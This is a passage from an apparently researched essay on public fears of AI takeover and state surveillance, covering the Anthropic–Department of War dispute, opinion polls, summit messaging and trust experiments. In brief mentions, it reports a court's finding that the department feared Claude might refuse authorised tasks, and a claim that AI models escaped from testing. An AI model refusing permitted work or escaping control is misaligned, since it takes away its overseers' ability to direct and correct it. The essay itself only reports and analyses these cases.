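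The department also had a reason that doesn't depend on wanting to spy on anyone. An army can't easily plan around a tool whose maker may object to how it is used. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department phone them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates too much uncertainty. This is a good argument for buying from someone else, which Amodei had offered to help the department do, but a weaker one for barring contractors from dealing with Anthropic on non-military work.

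Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. It found that Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the department had deployed it. It also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to an agreement. The judge could not see why the department would still want a contract with a company it really considered a saboteur.

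On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The two courts emphasised different dangers, since a company that can't alter a deployed model can still decide how to train the next one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to a rehearing.

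OpenAI made its own deal with the department. According to the OpenAI researcher's essay, both sides understand that the department will not use OpenAI's models for domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of purchased data about Americans. Anthropic had wanted a similar limit, so the quarrel seems to have been partly about who sets the limits and how. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". The researcher welcomed the deal but thought it too soon to declare victory, because so much depends on how well OpenAI can monitor what happens in classified settings.

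### Whose side the public took

More Americans sided with Anthropic than with the department. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* describes a survey of 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March. In all, 47 per cent sided with Anthropic, 31 per cent with Hegseth, and 21 per cent were unsure. Change Research describes support for Anthropic as holding "across party lines", but its own figures show a deep split:

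| | Side with Anthropic | Side with Hegseth |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 78% | 4% |
| Independents | 60% | 17% |
| Republicans | 14% | 62% |

Republicans had been less united in the ITIF poll two weeks earlier, before Trump intervened. Among those who knew about the dispute, 44 per cent thought penalising Anthropic was necessary for national security and 39 per cent called it government overreach. Trump's attack on a "radical left, woke company" may have prompted Republicans to follow the party line. But the polls also asked different questions. Change Research named Hegseth, so Republicans could tell from the question alone which side their party was on.

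In a poll for an advocacy group, Morning Consult (2026) found that 66 per cent of 2,200 adults thought the military should have safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, while 18 per cent thought it should not. Because the question combined the two uses, people who feared a runaway machine and people who feared state surveillance could both have said yes, so the answers can't show which use worried people more.

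### Experience, news and distrust

Most of the concern about AI surveillance didn't come from the dispute. On the day of the ITIF poll, 56 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the dispute, yet 53 per cent were already "very concerned" about the government using AI for mass surveillance of citizens.

Some of that concern probably comes from a general distrust of whoever is in power. YouGov found that Republicans trust the government's use of technology more than Democrats do, but older polls suggest that the parties might swap places under a Democratic president. In 2006, under George W. Bush, 75 per cent of Republicans and 37 per cent of Democrats found the NSA's surveillance programmes acceptable. In June 2013, under Barack Obama, Pew found that 52 per cent of Republicans and 64 per cent of Democrats did. The programmes and the questions were not identical, but it is hard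 to explain such a reversal by changes in the technology.

News can add to this distrust. Snowden's leaks in June 2013 revealed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of anything. Pew found that the share of Americans who approved of the government's collection of phone and internet data to fight terrorism fell from 50 per cent that July to 40 per cent in January 2014, as disclosures continued. This drop is about as clear as evidence from ordinary polls gets, but it measures approval of a programme rather than trust in the government. Trust was already low before the leaks, and a government shutdown in October 2013 gave people another reason to be angry with the government.

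The leaks also made fears of mass surveillance more reasonable. Before 2013, someone who said that the government was recording everybody's calls sounded paranoid. The leaks showed that this was close to the truth, although the NSA had collected records of the calls rather than the conversations. Better publicity therefore could not have reversed all of the loss in approval, because part of it did not come from a misunderstanding.

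The effect of direct experience is the hardest to measure. Most people never find out that a system has scored them. A commuter doesn't notice when the police scan their face and delete the data within a second, and Zaidan learned of his score only because someone leaked it. People the police wrongly stop do notice, but they are too few to show up in an ordinary survey. For most people, the relevant experience is probably of the police in general. That would help explain why trust in how British police use facial recognition could fall while comfort with the technology stayed the same.

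### Does catching criminals win people over?

Supporters of police surveillance argue that people will accept it once they see it working. The Home Office makes this case in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), which credits the technology with helping to catch thousands of dangerous criminals a year. Polls give this argument some support. In the University of Reading's survey, 89 per cent backed using facial recognition in criminal investigations, and the same share backed using it to find missing people. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*, based on a poll of 970 adults in February 2026, suggests that many people put security first despite concerns about privacy.

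But these surveys show only that people like the aim of catching criminals, not that seeing crime fall makes them more accepting of the cameras. To test that, researchers would have to compare opinion before and after the cameras were installed, in places that got them and places that didn't, and find out whether residents had noticed any change in crime.

Passengers who see the cameras and later hear that crime has fallen could also wrongly credit the cameras. Crime fell during the British Transport Police's railway operations, and the force made 13 arrests, but none resulted from a facial match. The force attributed the fall to wider policing and the presence of more officers.

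Even if facial recognition helps the police catch more criminals, that might not remove the fear of it. More than half of the Londoners in the Opinium poll wanted the police to use it only where there was a clear public benefit and strong safeguards. An arrest is evidence of the benefit but not of the safeguards. The Home Office seems to recognise this, since its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a specific law and an independent oversight body with powers to enforce standards. People who worry about burglars may be satisfied when the police catch more of them, but those arrests don't reassure people who worry about what a future government will do with the cameras.

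## How governments present AI as a public benefit

Governments that want people to accept AI seldom directly rebut fears of a runaway machine or a surveillance state. More often, they give their AI policy a more hopeful name, promise growth and better public services, warn that a rival country will get ahead, or tell people they are afraid of the wrong thing. These approaches aren't necessarily dishonest, because AI can bring real benefits, but each leaves something out, sometimes the very thing people were worried about.

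### From "safety" to "impact"

Since 2023 governments have held a series of international summits on AI, and the official names have moved away from danger:

| Summit | Official name | How the joint text describes the danger | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and problems of control | 28 countries and the EU |
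| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Safety and security, alongside inequality | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | "potential security aspects" | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |

The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with AI's "enormous global opportunities", and its signatories wanted to foster public trust. It also refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is a diplomatic way of describing the fear that AI will take over. Governments promised benefits from the start, but they have since said less about the dangers. The New Delhi Declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", while "voluntary" appears ten times.

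Neither the Bletchley text nor the New Delhi text mentions surveillance. The Bletchley text lists privacy and human rights among the things to protect, but the New Delhi text mentions neither. The Paris text, as reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), covers only civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits, so the summits have largely avoided military uses.

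Part of the change may have an innocent explanation. Ninety countries, including China, Russia, Iran and the United States, will find less to agree on than 28 would. Nolan (2026) also notes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that this was the first of these summits in the Global South. Poorer countries have good reason to care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. Still, being vague about danger isn't enough to make a text acceptable to everyone. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement (Business Standard, 2025), though both endorsed the one in New Delhi.

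The size of the group can't explain why Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute. When the government founded it in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said it would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme, according to The Independent. On 14 February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee's chair that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He insisted that its work "won't change", but his department said it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". (The American government renamed its AI Safety Institute a few months later, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

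After renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the British government still accepted that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, according to a written statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). But it dropped the institute's focus on bias, which matters more to people who fear the state, because biased software can lead officials to wrong innocent people. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections to this change. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the AI industry, also disliked the Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. People who worry about surveillance could reasonably find a security institute with military partners less reassuring than the institute it replaced.

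The British technology department, DSIT (2025), called the name change a "reset" and linked it to a plan for "a decade of national renewal". The government also announced that Anthropic would help it transform public services, as Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*.

### Promises of growth and better services

National AI plans are partly written for investors and civil servants, but they also tell the public what AI is for. Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision‐Making*, compared how the United States, the European Union and China describe the problem their AI policies are meant to solve. They found an "innovation gap" in the American documents, a "trust deficit" in the European ones and a "stability risk" in the Chinese ones. The table sets these beside Britain's and India's messages:

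| Government | What it promises | What it treats as the problem |
|---|---|---|
| United States | World leadership in AI, through private companies | Rules that slow companies down |
| European Union | AI that people can trust | Too little trust |
| China | Growth, better social services, national security | Threats to stability |
| Britain | Growth, and a state that works better | Slow adoption |
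| India | "Welfare for all" | Unequal access to AI |

The US government presents regulation itself as the danger. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for the removal of policies that unnecessarily hinder AI. An earlier order by President Trump led officials to rewrite their guidance to federal agencies and remove every reference to the Biden-era Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The blueprint said that citizens should not face discrimination by algorithms and should be able to seek a review of important automated decisions. The plan also addresses some dangers of AI, calling for research on controlling AI systems and for tests of whether models threaten national security. It does more to address fears of an AI takeover than fears of the government.

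The EU goes furthest in treating the state as a possible source of harm. Its AI Act classes systems that decide who gets welfare as high-risk, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, bans social scoring and restricts live facial recognition by the police. European officials present these rules as a condition for using AI widely, reasoning that people will accept AI if the law has made it safe. Mark and Morison are sceptical, because an explanation doesn't give a person any more power over the agency that made the decision.

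In August 2025 China's government launched "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through industry, public services and government. Its 2017 national plan had promised growth, better social services and stronger national security. Because the government presents security as a benefit of AI, officials may promote the same cameras that some citizens fear, and the official message does not address that fear separately.

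Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 was part of an effort to "turbocharge AI" and make the country a world leader in it. Ministers want AI to drive growth and reshape the public sector. Mark and Morison contrast this ambition with public failures, including the algorithm that set British school-leavers' exam grades in 2020 and the Dutch system that wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud. People remember such cases, and they can't learn from a promise of faster services what will happen when the software is wrong about them.

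Mark and Morison argue that all three powers they studied have softened their rules since 2024, despite describing the problem very differently. They hand-picked prominent documents, so their study is good evidence of what governments chose to emphasise but weaker evidence of how officials apply the rules. If they are right, the EU has given people a reason to doubt AI, because it told them to trust AI on the basis of its strict laws and then relaxed those laws.

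### A race against a rival

The American plan's full title begins "Winning the Race", and officials often cite the rivalry with China in response to people who want AI to slow down. David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser, made this argument at Davos in January 2026. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that he called fear of AI a "self-inflicted injury". He worried that a "fit of pessimism" and some 1,200 state AI laws could make America lose its lead. He also cited a Stanford report in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, saw AI as more beneficial than harmful.

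This argument treats public opinion as a strategic weakness and implies that voters who doubt AI are helping the other side. The figures don't support that conclusion. American companies have built the world's strongest models while the American public has been among the most pessimistic about AI, so public optimism doesn't seem necessary for the lead. Chinese respondents may also have told pollsters they were optimistic because it was the safe answer.

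The race argument has some force. If a less careful government would build a dangerous system anyway, a country that stops on its own gives up its influence without preventing the danger. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, argues in *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) that the most advanced AI will keep developing whatever individual countries decide. That is nearly true of Britain's decisions, but much less true of those made in the United States, where the leading companies are. The argument also depends on China refusing any agreement to slow down together.

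A race with China does little to calm either fear. A machine that escapes human control is dangerous whoever built it, and companies in a hurry have less time for tests. An American victory would not stop American agencies from watching Americans, though officials can say it would protect people from Chinese-style control. Sacks himself wrote in June 2026 that America would not really have won "if we beat China but end up with a CCP-style social credit system" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party).

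### "It's not the Terminator. It's 1984"

Sacks has also tried to persuade people that they fear the wrong dystopia, most clearly on a podcast by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. a16z's *David Sacks* (2025) dates the episode to 3 November 2025. In the transcript in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), he says that the biggest risk of AI "was not described by James Cameron", who directed *Terminator*, but by George Orwell. "In my view, it's not the Terminator. it's 1984," he adds.

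Sacks was talking mainly about censorship. Colorado, Illinois and California had adopted rules against algorithmic discrimination, which he said would make a developer liable if its model's output put a protected group at a disadvantage, even if the output was accurate. He expected developers to guard against such claims by adding a filter that would distort the model's answers, resulting in AI that "rewrites history in real time" to suit whoever is in power. His example was Google's Gemini, which had produced a picture of a Black George Washington. Turning to surveillance, he said an AI assistant will know everything about its user, which makes it "the perfect tool for the government to monitor and control you". He concluded that the fear of runaway AI was producing regulations that would give the government this kind of control.

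Sacks is right that if companies needed a licence to release a model, officials could use the licence to punish companies whose models gave answers they disliked. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War shows that an American government is willing to put heavy pressure on an AI company. But Sacks conflates censorship with surveillance. A law against discrimination may lead a company to distort an answer, but it doesn't let the police read anyone's conversations. Some regulation, such as a ban on agencies buying Americans' personal data in bulk, would directly reduce surveillance.

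*What Orwell's '1984' Reveals About the Threat of AI*, a Miller's Book Review essay responding to Sacks, points out that Orwell's Party ruled with 1940s technology. The danger in the novel is a lawless one-party state, which better technology would only make more effective. On this reading, anyone who takes *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as a guide to AI should start by limiting what governments may do with AI.

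In the interview, Sacks relied on competition instead. He wanted many companies to build models and people to be able to run open-source models on their own machines, where nobody else controls their data. That would help someone who fears that a chatbot will lie to them or report on them, but not someone whose face the police scan in the street, because that person did not choose the software.

Sacks dismissed the fear of a runaway machine too quickly. He argued that AI doesn't set its own objectives and has to be told what to do. But the calculating machine in Bostrom's story was also following instructions, and AI models escaped from testing only eight months after the interview. Someone can also agree with everything Sacks said about Orwell and still fear a runaway machine.

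By June 2026 Sacks had left the post of AI adviser and was chairing the president's council on science and technology. He turned the same fear against Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, and Fortune (2026) reported that the plan would give Americans dividends, voting rights and seats on the companies' boards. According to Asianet Newsable, Sacks replied on 5 June that people who feared a central bank digital currency should fear "Central Government AI" even more. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports his prediction that such AI would "curate reality", "mass surveil Americans" and make benefits depend on approved behaviour.

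The argument that public ownership could enable surveillance is better than the one about discrimination laws. Sanders said his bill would let the federal government use its votes to block company decisions that could harm Americans, and a later government could use those votes to demand access to users' data. The risk depends on the fund's design, since a fund that received dividends but had no votes would share the money without giving officials any control. A government can also use a company's technology for surveillance without owning the company, by buying the data or hiring the company.

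Sacks has called several different things "Orwellian." In August 2025 he used the word for a future in which a single AI model or faction rules the rest, Fortune (2025) reported. He then applied it to state laws, and later to public ownership. Each time, his remedy was to leave AI development to competing private companies. He may well be sincere, but he has used fear of surveillance to argue against government power over AI companies much more than against government power over citizens.

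Sacks saw public stakes as a route to a surveillance state, but within hours of his post, Trump told reporters that the public could become "a partner with the companies" and share in their success. He suggested this would make AI more popular, saying, "And by doing that, they're going to like it better."

### The case for a better message

Some people who want governments to promote AI think the public relies on films and rumours to understand it. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that many people see AI as "either a science fiction movie" or a threat to their jobs, and that government has not helped them "separate fact from fiction".

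The Tony Blair Institute makes the fullest case. Its July 2026 commentary reports that 45 per cent of British adults see AI as a risk to society and only 16 per cent see it as an opportunity. The Institute warns that governments may respond with crude measures, such as bans on new data centres, and so lose growth and better services. It cites nuclear power as a precedent, arguing that after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, public anxiety and hasty political decisions held the technology back for decades and left countries with dirtier and less reliable energy.

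Nuclear power is a good warning about the harm fear can do, but that fear followed accidents. Preventing them would have done more to keep the public's trust than better publicity. The institute partly accepts this. In *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025), it wrote that preventing a "Fukushima moment" for AI should be a top priority, and that trust can't come "simply through marketing or persuasion".

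According to the commentary, trust in AI is far higher in India (76 per cent), Nigeria (79) and China (68), where people have heard AI described as an opportunity. This doesn't show that the message produced the trust. People in these countries may be more hopeful because technology has recently improved their lives, and their governments may be promoting AI because it is already popular. The United States is hard to reconcile with the theory that promotion builds trust, because its government has promoted AI about as loudly as any since January 2025, and Americans have become more negative about it.

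The 2025 paper has better evidence, from an Ipsos survey of 3,727 British adults. Among people who used AI every week, 26 per cent saw it as a risk to society, compared with 56 per cent of those who didn't use it. The link between use and optimism remained after the researchers allowed for age and other traits. They admit that each probably influences the other, because people who trust AI are also more willing to try it. Using AI may not reduce fear of an AI takeover, though, since frequent users in YouGov's American poll were more worried about extinction than people who never used it.

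The institute distinguishes between AI that people choose to use and can stop using, such as ChatGPT, and systems they don't choose and may not know exist, such as those that check their benefit claims or predict crime in their street. Surveillance fear is about these unchosen systems, so more experience with tools like ChatGPT may do little to reduce it.

It advises governments to begin with small improvements that many people will notice and that don't require settling "more complex ethical or institutional challenges upfront", and then to use the goodwill to pursue deeper reform. This is a sensible way to run a software project, but it has a flaw as a way to earn trust, because the early projects are chosen for avoiding the questions that the later ones will raise. A quick and reliable booking system doesn't show that the same government will be fair when it uses AI to investigate people,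 and O'Neill would say that trust carried over from the booking system to the investigations is badly placed.

As well as quick wins, the institute wants independent testing, clear accountability, and redress for people whom AI systems harm, including in policing and welfare. But it also recommends digital identity to build trust online, and a state-backed system for verifying who people are looks like part of the problem to someone who fears surveillance.

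### When the worry is justified

The main objection to presenting AI as a public benefit is that it can treat reasonable worries as misunderstandings. Some worries rest on mistakes that governments should correct, but others come from people who understand the situation quite well. The governors who spoke to Axios found that people associate AI with surveillance, fakery and a loss of control. AI-assisted surveillance and fakery already exist, and experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is, so an information campaign would have few false beliefs to correct here.

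British polling suggests that people want stronger rules more than a better explanation. Mr Branding's *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025), a blog post on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, reports that 89 per cent of the public support an independent regulator for AI. The researchers concluded that the government's move away from regulation was increasingly out of step with the public. Changing the government's message without changing its policy would not give people the regulation they asked for.

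The think tank IPPR (2026) agrees with the Tony Blair Institute that a "techlash" is coming, but argues that British policy concentrates on growing the AI industry and has never explained how most people's lives would improve. It wants a public fund that shares the profits. If IPPR is right, the promise of benefits is failing because it is too vague about who gets them, and repeating it more confidently won't help. The two think tanks may both be right, since the Tony Blair Institute is mainly concerned with whether services improve and IPPR with who receives the money.

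Governments also weaken their message when they expand surveillance. British ministers promise that AI will speed up public services while more police forces scan faces in the street. Sacks was working for the American administration when he warned about *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and that administration was soon fighting Anthropic over the company's ban on mass surveillance. Both governments gave reasons for their actions, but people deciding whether to trust the state with AI will reasonably consider what it does with AI as well as what it promises.

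### What the plans had delivered by late 2026

Governments have found it easier to remove rules than to produce benefits. In the United States, Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI and in December 2025 signed an order to weaken state AI regulation. He also wanted a ten-year ban on state AI rules, but Congress dropped it from a budget bill. The changes he did make matter to AI companies, but an ordinary American would have trouble naming a service that improved because of them.

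Governments can also point to the money involved. The EU set out to mobilise €200 billion for AI, and Nolan credited the New Delhi summit with a $200 billion boost. These figures measure intentions and spending, but they don't show whether the public benefited, for example whether patients saw a doctor sooner.

A 2024 National Audit Office survey of 87 British government bodies found that 37 per cent were using AI and about 70 per cent were testing or planning it. The government's AI plan followed in January 2025. Eighteen months later, the Tony Blair Institute wrote that AI's promise "remains abstract for most people". The institute strongly supports the government's ambitions, so its comment carries more weight than the same comment from an opponent. However, the comment is about advanced economies in general, and particular services may have improved without most people noticing.

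Governments have again begun to change how they present AI. Switzerland will host the next summit in June 2027 and has called it simply the Geneva AI Summit, which a Swiss official told ThePrint fits the country's neutrality. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications lists two priorities, prosperity and then "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". In Washington, Trump's talk of a partnership adds a share of the profits to the older promise of national victory. Sharing profits could make up for some lost wages, but it would not make a model easier to control or stop an agency from buying someone's location data.

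## Whether promises of benefit raise trust in government

A government that promises quicker refunds and shorter queues hopes that people who expect to gain from AI will trust the state that uses it. When researchers tested this on a British online panel, people who read about the benefits of AI trusted the government slightly more, but they also felt more strongly that they were losing control over its decisions.

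### How delegation weakens control

The researchers started from principal-agent theory, which is about what happens when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) who knows more about it. When a car owner goes to a mechanic, for example, she can't easily tell whether the car needs a new gearbox, and the mechanic earns more if it does. Citizens are in a similar position when they delegate decisions to a government. If the government then delegates some of those decisions to AI, citizens have to rely on officials to supervise a system that the officials may not understand either.

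The car owner has some protection, because she can get a second opinion, take the car elsewhere or demand her money back. Control over a government's AI depends on three similar conditions:

- People can assess how the AI reaches its decisions.
- The government can take the work back and do it without AI.
- People can contest a decision and get it changed.

People can suffer badly when these conditions are not met. According to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), the Dutch system that wrongly accused parents of benefit fraud affected 26,000 families, disproportionately those with dual nationality or a migrant background. Unlike the car owner, these families could not go elsewhere, so they depended heavily on a working appeals process.

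Governments often outsource the building of AI to private companies, which adds another step of delegation. *New development principal-agent issues when governments embrace AI* (2026) treats the officials as principals and the companies as their agents, whose aims may differ from the government's. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War was partly about who controls that step.

### A test on British respondents

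The experiment tested what the theory predicts about perceived control, people's sense that they and their elected representatives still direct the decisions that affect them. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, matched the sample to the British population on age, sex and political affiliation, and analysed answers from 1,198 participants. They preregistered their main predictions.

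Each person read three scenarios set in an imagined version of their own country. The scenarios covered tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions, which determine whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five versions of each scenario. In the first version, officials or judges did the work. In the second, AI did it and brought clear benefits, such as giving welfare applicants an answer in days instead of weeks.

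Each of the other three versions repeated these benefits and added a paragraph about one risk. In the tax scenario, one described an agency that had laid off so many auditors that nobody could find the cause of the AI's mistakes. Another described an appeals process in which the AI reviewed objections to its own decisions, and a taxpayer had to go to court to reach a human. In the third, the manufacturer refused to reveal how the system worked.

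After each scenario, people rated two statements about trusting the government and two about losing control, on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the averages:

| What people read | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| Benefits, but the state can't go back | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Benefits, but decisions are hard to contest | 2.76 | 5.36 |
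| Benefits, but nobody can assess the AI | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits raised trust by only half a point. The average was still below the midpoint of 4, so even people who read only about benefits leaned towards distrust. Adding one paragraph about a risk lowered trust by about a full point compared with the benefits alone, and it made little difference which risk people read about.

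The researchers also asked whether the state should use more, less or about the same amount of AI. About 45 per cent wanted more after reading about officials, but only 23 per cent did after reading about beneficial AI. The researchers suggest that the AI in the scenario had met most of the demand. That probably explains part of the difference, but judging by their statistical tables, the share who wanted less AI rose from roughly 17 to 28 per cent. Some people evidently disliked government use of AI even when nothing went wrong. After reading about a risk, between 66 and 71 per cent wanted less.

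The researchers report that 45.4 per cent of people felt a lack of control after reading about officials, the same share they give for people who wanted more AI. The figure for AI roughly matches the tables, but the figure for control can't be checked against them, so the averages are a safer guide.

### What the scores can't show

The comparison between officials and AI was not quite fair. The officials in the scenarios were slow and made mistakes, and the judges were tired and inconsistent, while the AI in the benefits version had no faults. People may have been responding to a better service, whoever provided it. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of better service, the researchers would have needed a version in which the government hired more staff and the officials became as quick as the AI.

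The measure of trust has a similar problem. One of its two statements was that people can trust the government "to make quick and good decisions". Someone who has just read that AI processes tax returns in seconds may agree with the word "quick" without thinking any better of the government's motives. The other statement, that the government always acts in its citizens' best interests, is closer to the concern behind surveillance fears, but the researchers did not report separately how much agreement with each statement changed.

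The researchers describe the loss of control as consistent across all three subjects, which is slightly too strong. When they analysed welfare alone, the effect of beneficial AI on perceived control was small enough that chance could explain it, and two of the three risks had no clear effect on trust. Each subject had only about 240 people per version, so the welfare results may just be less precise. Or people who expect slow and unfair treatment from a welfare office may put up with more from a machine.

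The paragraphs about risk described failures that had already happened, not just possible ones, sometimes in loaded language. One called the tax system a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus" and said that "an anonymous machine" made the important decisions. People then rated how much they agreed that "anonymous forces" made decisions affecting their lives. The similar wording may have made them more likely to agree, although the paragraphs on the other two risks had almost the same effect without it.

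None of the versions included a safeguard that worked, such as an agency keeping enough auditors to take over from the AI or giving every applicant a quick appeal to a human. The results show that people dislike uncontrolled AI in government, but they don't show that people would react badly to a government that admitted a risk and dealt with it.

The scenarios were also hypothetical and the panel was opt-in, so the exact effect sizes are an unreliable guide to how the whole British public would react to a real change in a tax office.

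### Failure by success

The researchers worry about a pattern they call "failure by success". A government first uses AI for routine work, and people like the quicker service. Encouraged, the government uses AI more widely and lets go of the staff who used to do the work. People gradually notice that nobody can explain or reverse the decisions, and trust falls below where it began.

The experiment supports the last step, because people who learned of the risks did trust the government less. But it didn't test the whole sequence. In the theory, people enjoy the benefits for years before they learn of the risks, whereas participants who read about a risk read about the benefits at the same time. Long experience of a good service might limit the loss of trust when problems come out, or it might make people feel deceived.

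The OECD's survey gives some reason to doubt that learning more about AI makes people trust the state less. Across its member countries, about three in ten of those who said they could explain AI to others were very optimistic about how governments would use it, compared with about two in ten of those with only a general idea of AI and about one in ten of those least familiar with it. This evidence is indirect, because someone can understand chatbots well and know nothing about how the local welfare office uses AI. People who say they know a lot about AI also tend to be younger and better educated. The OECD leaves open whether wider use will make people more positive or more aware of the risks.

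"Failure by success" is therefore a plausible warning that nobody has yet confirmed. It is most likely to come true where a government saves money by cutting the people who could check the AI, since it then has no way to go back to relying on them. A government that used the time saved to hear more appeals would run much less risk.

### Why good results may not persuade

The people in the British experiment had no reason to dispute the benefits, because the researchers had asked them to imagine a country in which AI worked as described. A real government has to convince people that its claims are true. Governments often try to do this by running a pilot project and publishing the results, but people may misread results they don't like.

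Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in a way that protects what one already believes. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, looked for it in two preregistered experiments in Germany. In the first, 1,692 people answered questions about their attitudes to AI and then saw the results of a supposed trial of parking permits. Some saw these numbers:

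| Who processed the applications | Satisfied applicants | Dissatisfied applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist clerks | 348 | 98 |
| AI | 202 | 41 |

The clerks had more satisfied applicants than the AI, but only because they had processed more applications. The AI satisfied 83 per cent of its applicants, and the clerks satisfied 78 per cent. Other people saw the same numbers with the labels swapped, so that the clerks had the higher rate. A comparison group saw the numbers under the names of two municipalities, with no mention of AI.

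When the table compared municipalities, people's attitudes to AI made no difference to whether they picked the better one. When it compared clerks with AI, people whose views strongly matched the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to find it than the comparison group, and people whose views strongly contradicted it were more than 20 points less likely. Both sceptics and enthusiasts tended to make this mistake, with people who liked AI misreading the tables in which the clerks did better.

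The second experiment, with 2,464 people, found a similar pattern for the safety of self-driving cars. For predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend, people again did worse when the numbers contradicted their attitudes, but they did no better when the numbers agreed. Wanting stricter regulation of AI clearly affected only how people read the results about prisoners.

Some of this may be guesswork more than self-deception. Only 52 per cent of the people who compared clerks with AI got the parking question right, barely better than chance. Someone who can't work out a table, or doesn't want to make the effort, may sensibly rely on what they already think. Hemesath and Tepe also note that people who distrust the source of a study have a reason to give its numbers less weight. A government could reduce the guessing by publishing percentages instead of raw counts, but that would not reduce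 distrust of the source.

General assurances don't seem to work much better. Biały and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in Belgium in which information about ethical AI had little effect on trust in government AI projects. People's privacy concerns and their existing trust in the government and AI were better predictors of their views.

Many people in Britain would be hard to persuade in this way. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports an Opinium survey of more than 2,000 adults for the innovation charity Nesta. It found that 40 per cent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41 per cent thought AI was dangerous and that the public sector should not use it. The half-point rise in trust in the British experiment is therefore probably more than a publicity campaign could achieve. A refund that arrives in days might do more,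 because people would notice it without having to interpret a table.

### What people want from AI rules

Many governments promise innovation, but people tend to put safety first when they have to choose. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents repeatedly chose between two proposals whose features varied at random. This design measures how much each feature affects the choice without asking people directly what matters to them.

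People chose one proposal from each of nine pairs, three about AI at work, three about AI in policing and three about AI in warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI's harms or to strengthen innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 per cent of the time, and those aimed at innovation about 44 per cent. This 12-point gap was about four times as large as the average preference for government over firms, or for international over national rules.

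The preference for safety was about equally strong in all three areas. People also preferred government to firms in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference at work. The countries differed more:

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or firms |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Germany, United States | Safety, strongly | Government |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference |
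| India | Leaned towards safety | No clear preference |
| China | Leaned towards safety | Government |

In China, the preference for safety was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may give economic growth more weight, and that people in Brazil and South Africa may doubt that their governments can manage such a complicated technology. Both explanations are reasonable, but the experiment did not test either. The samples came from online panels, and about 39 per cent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, though excluding them gave similar results.

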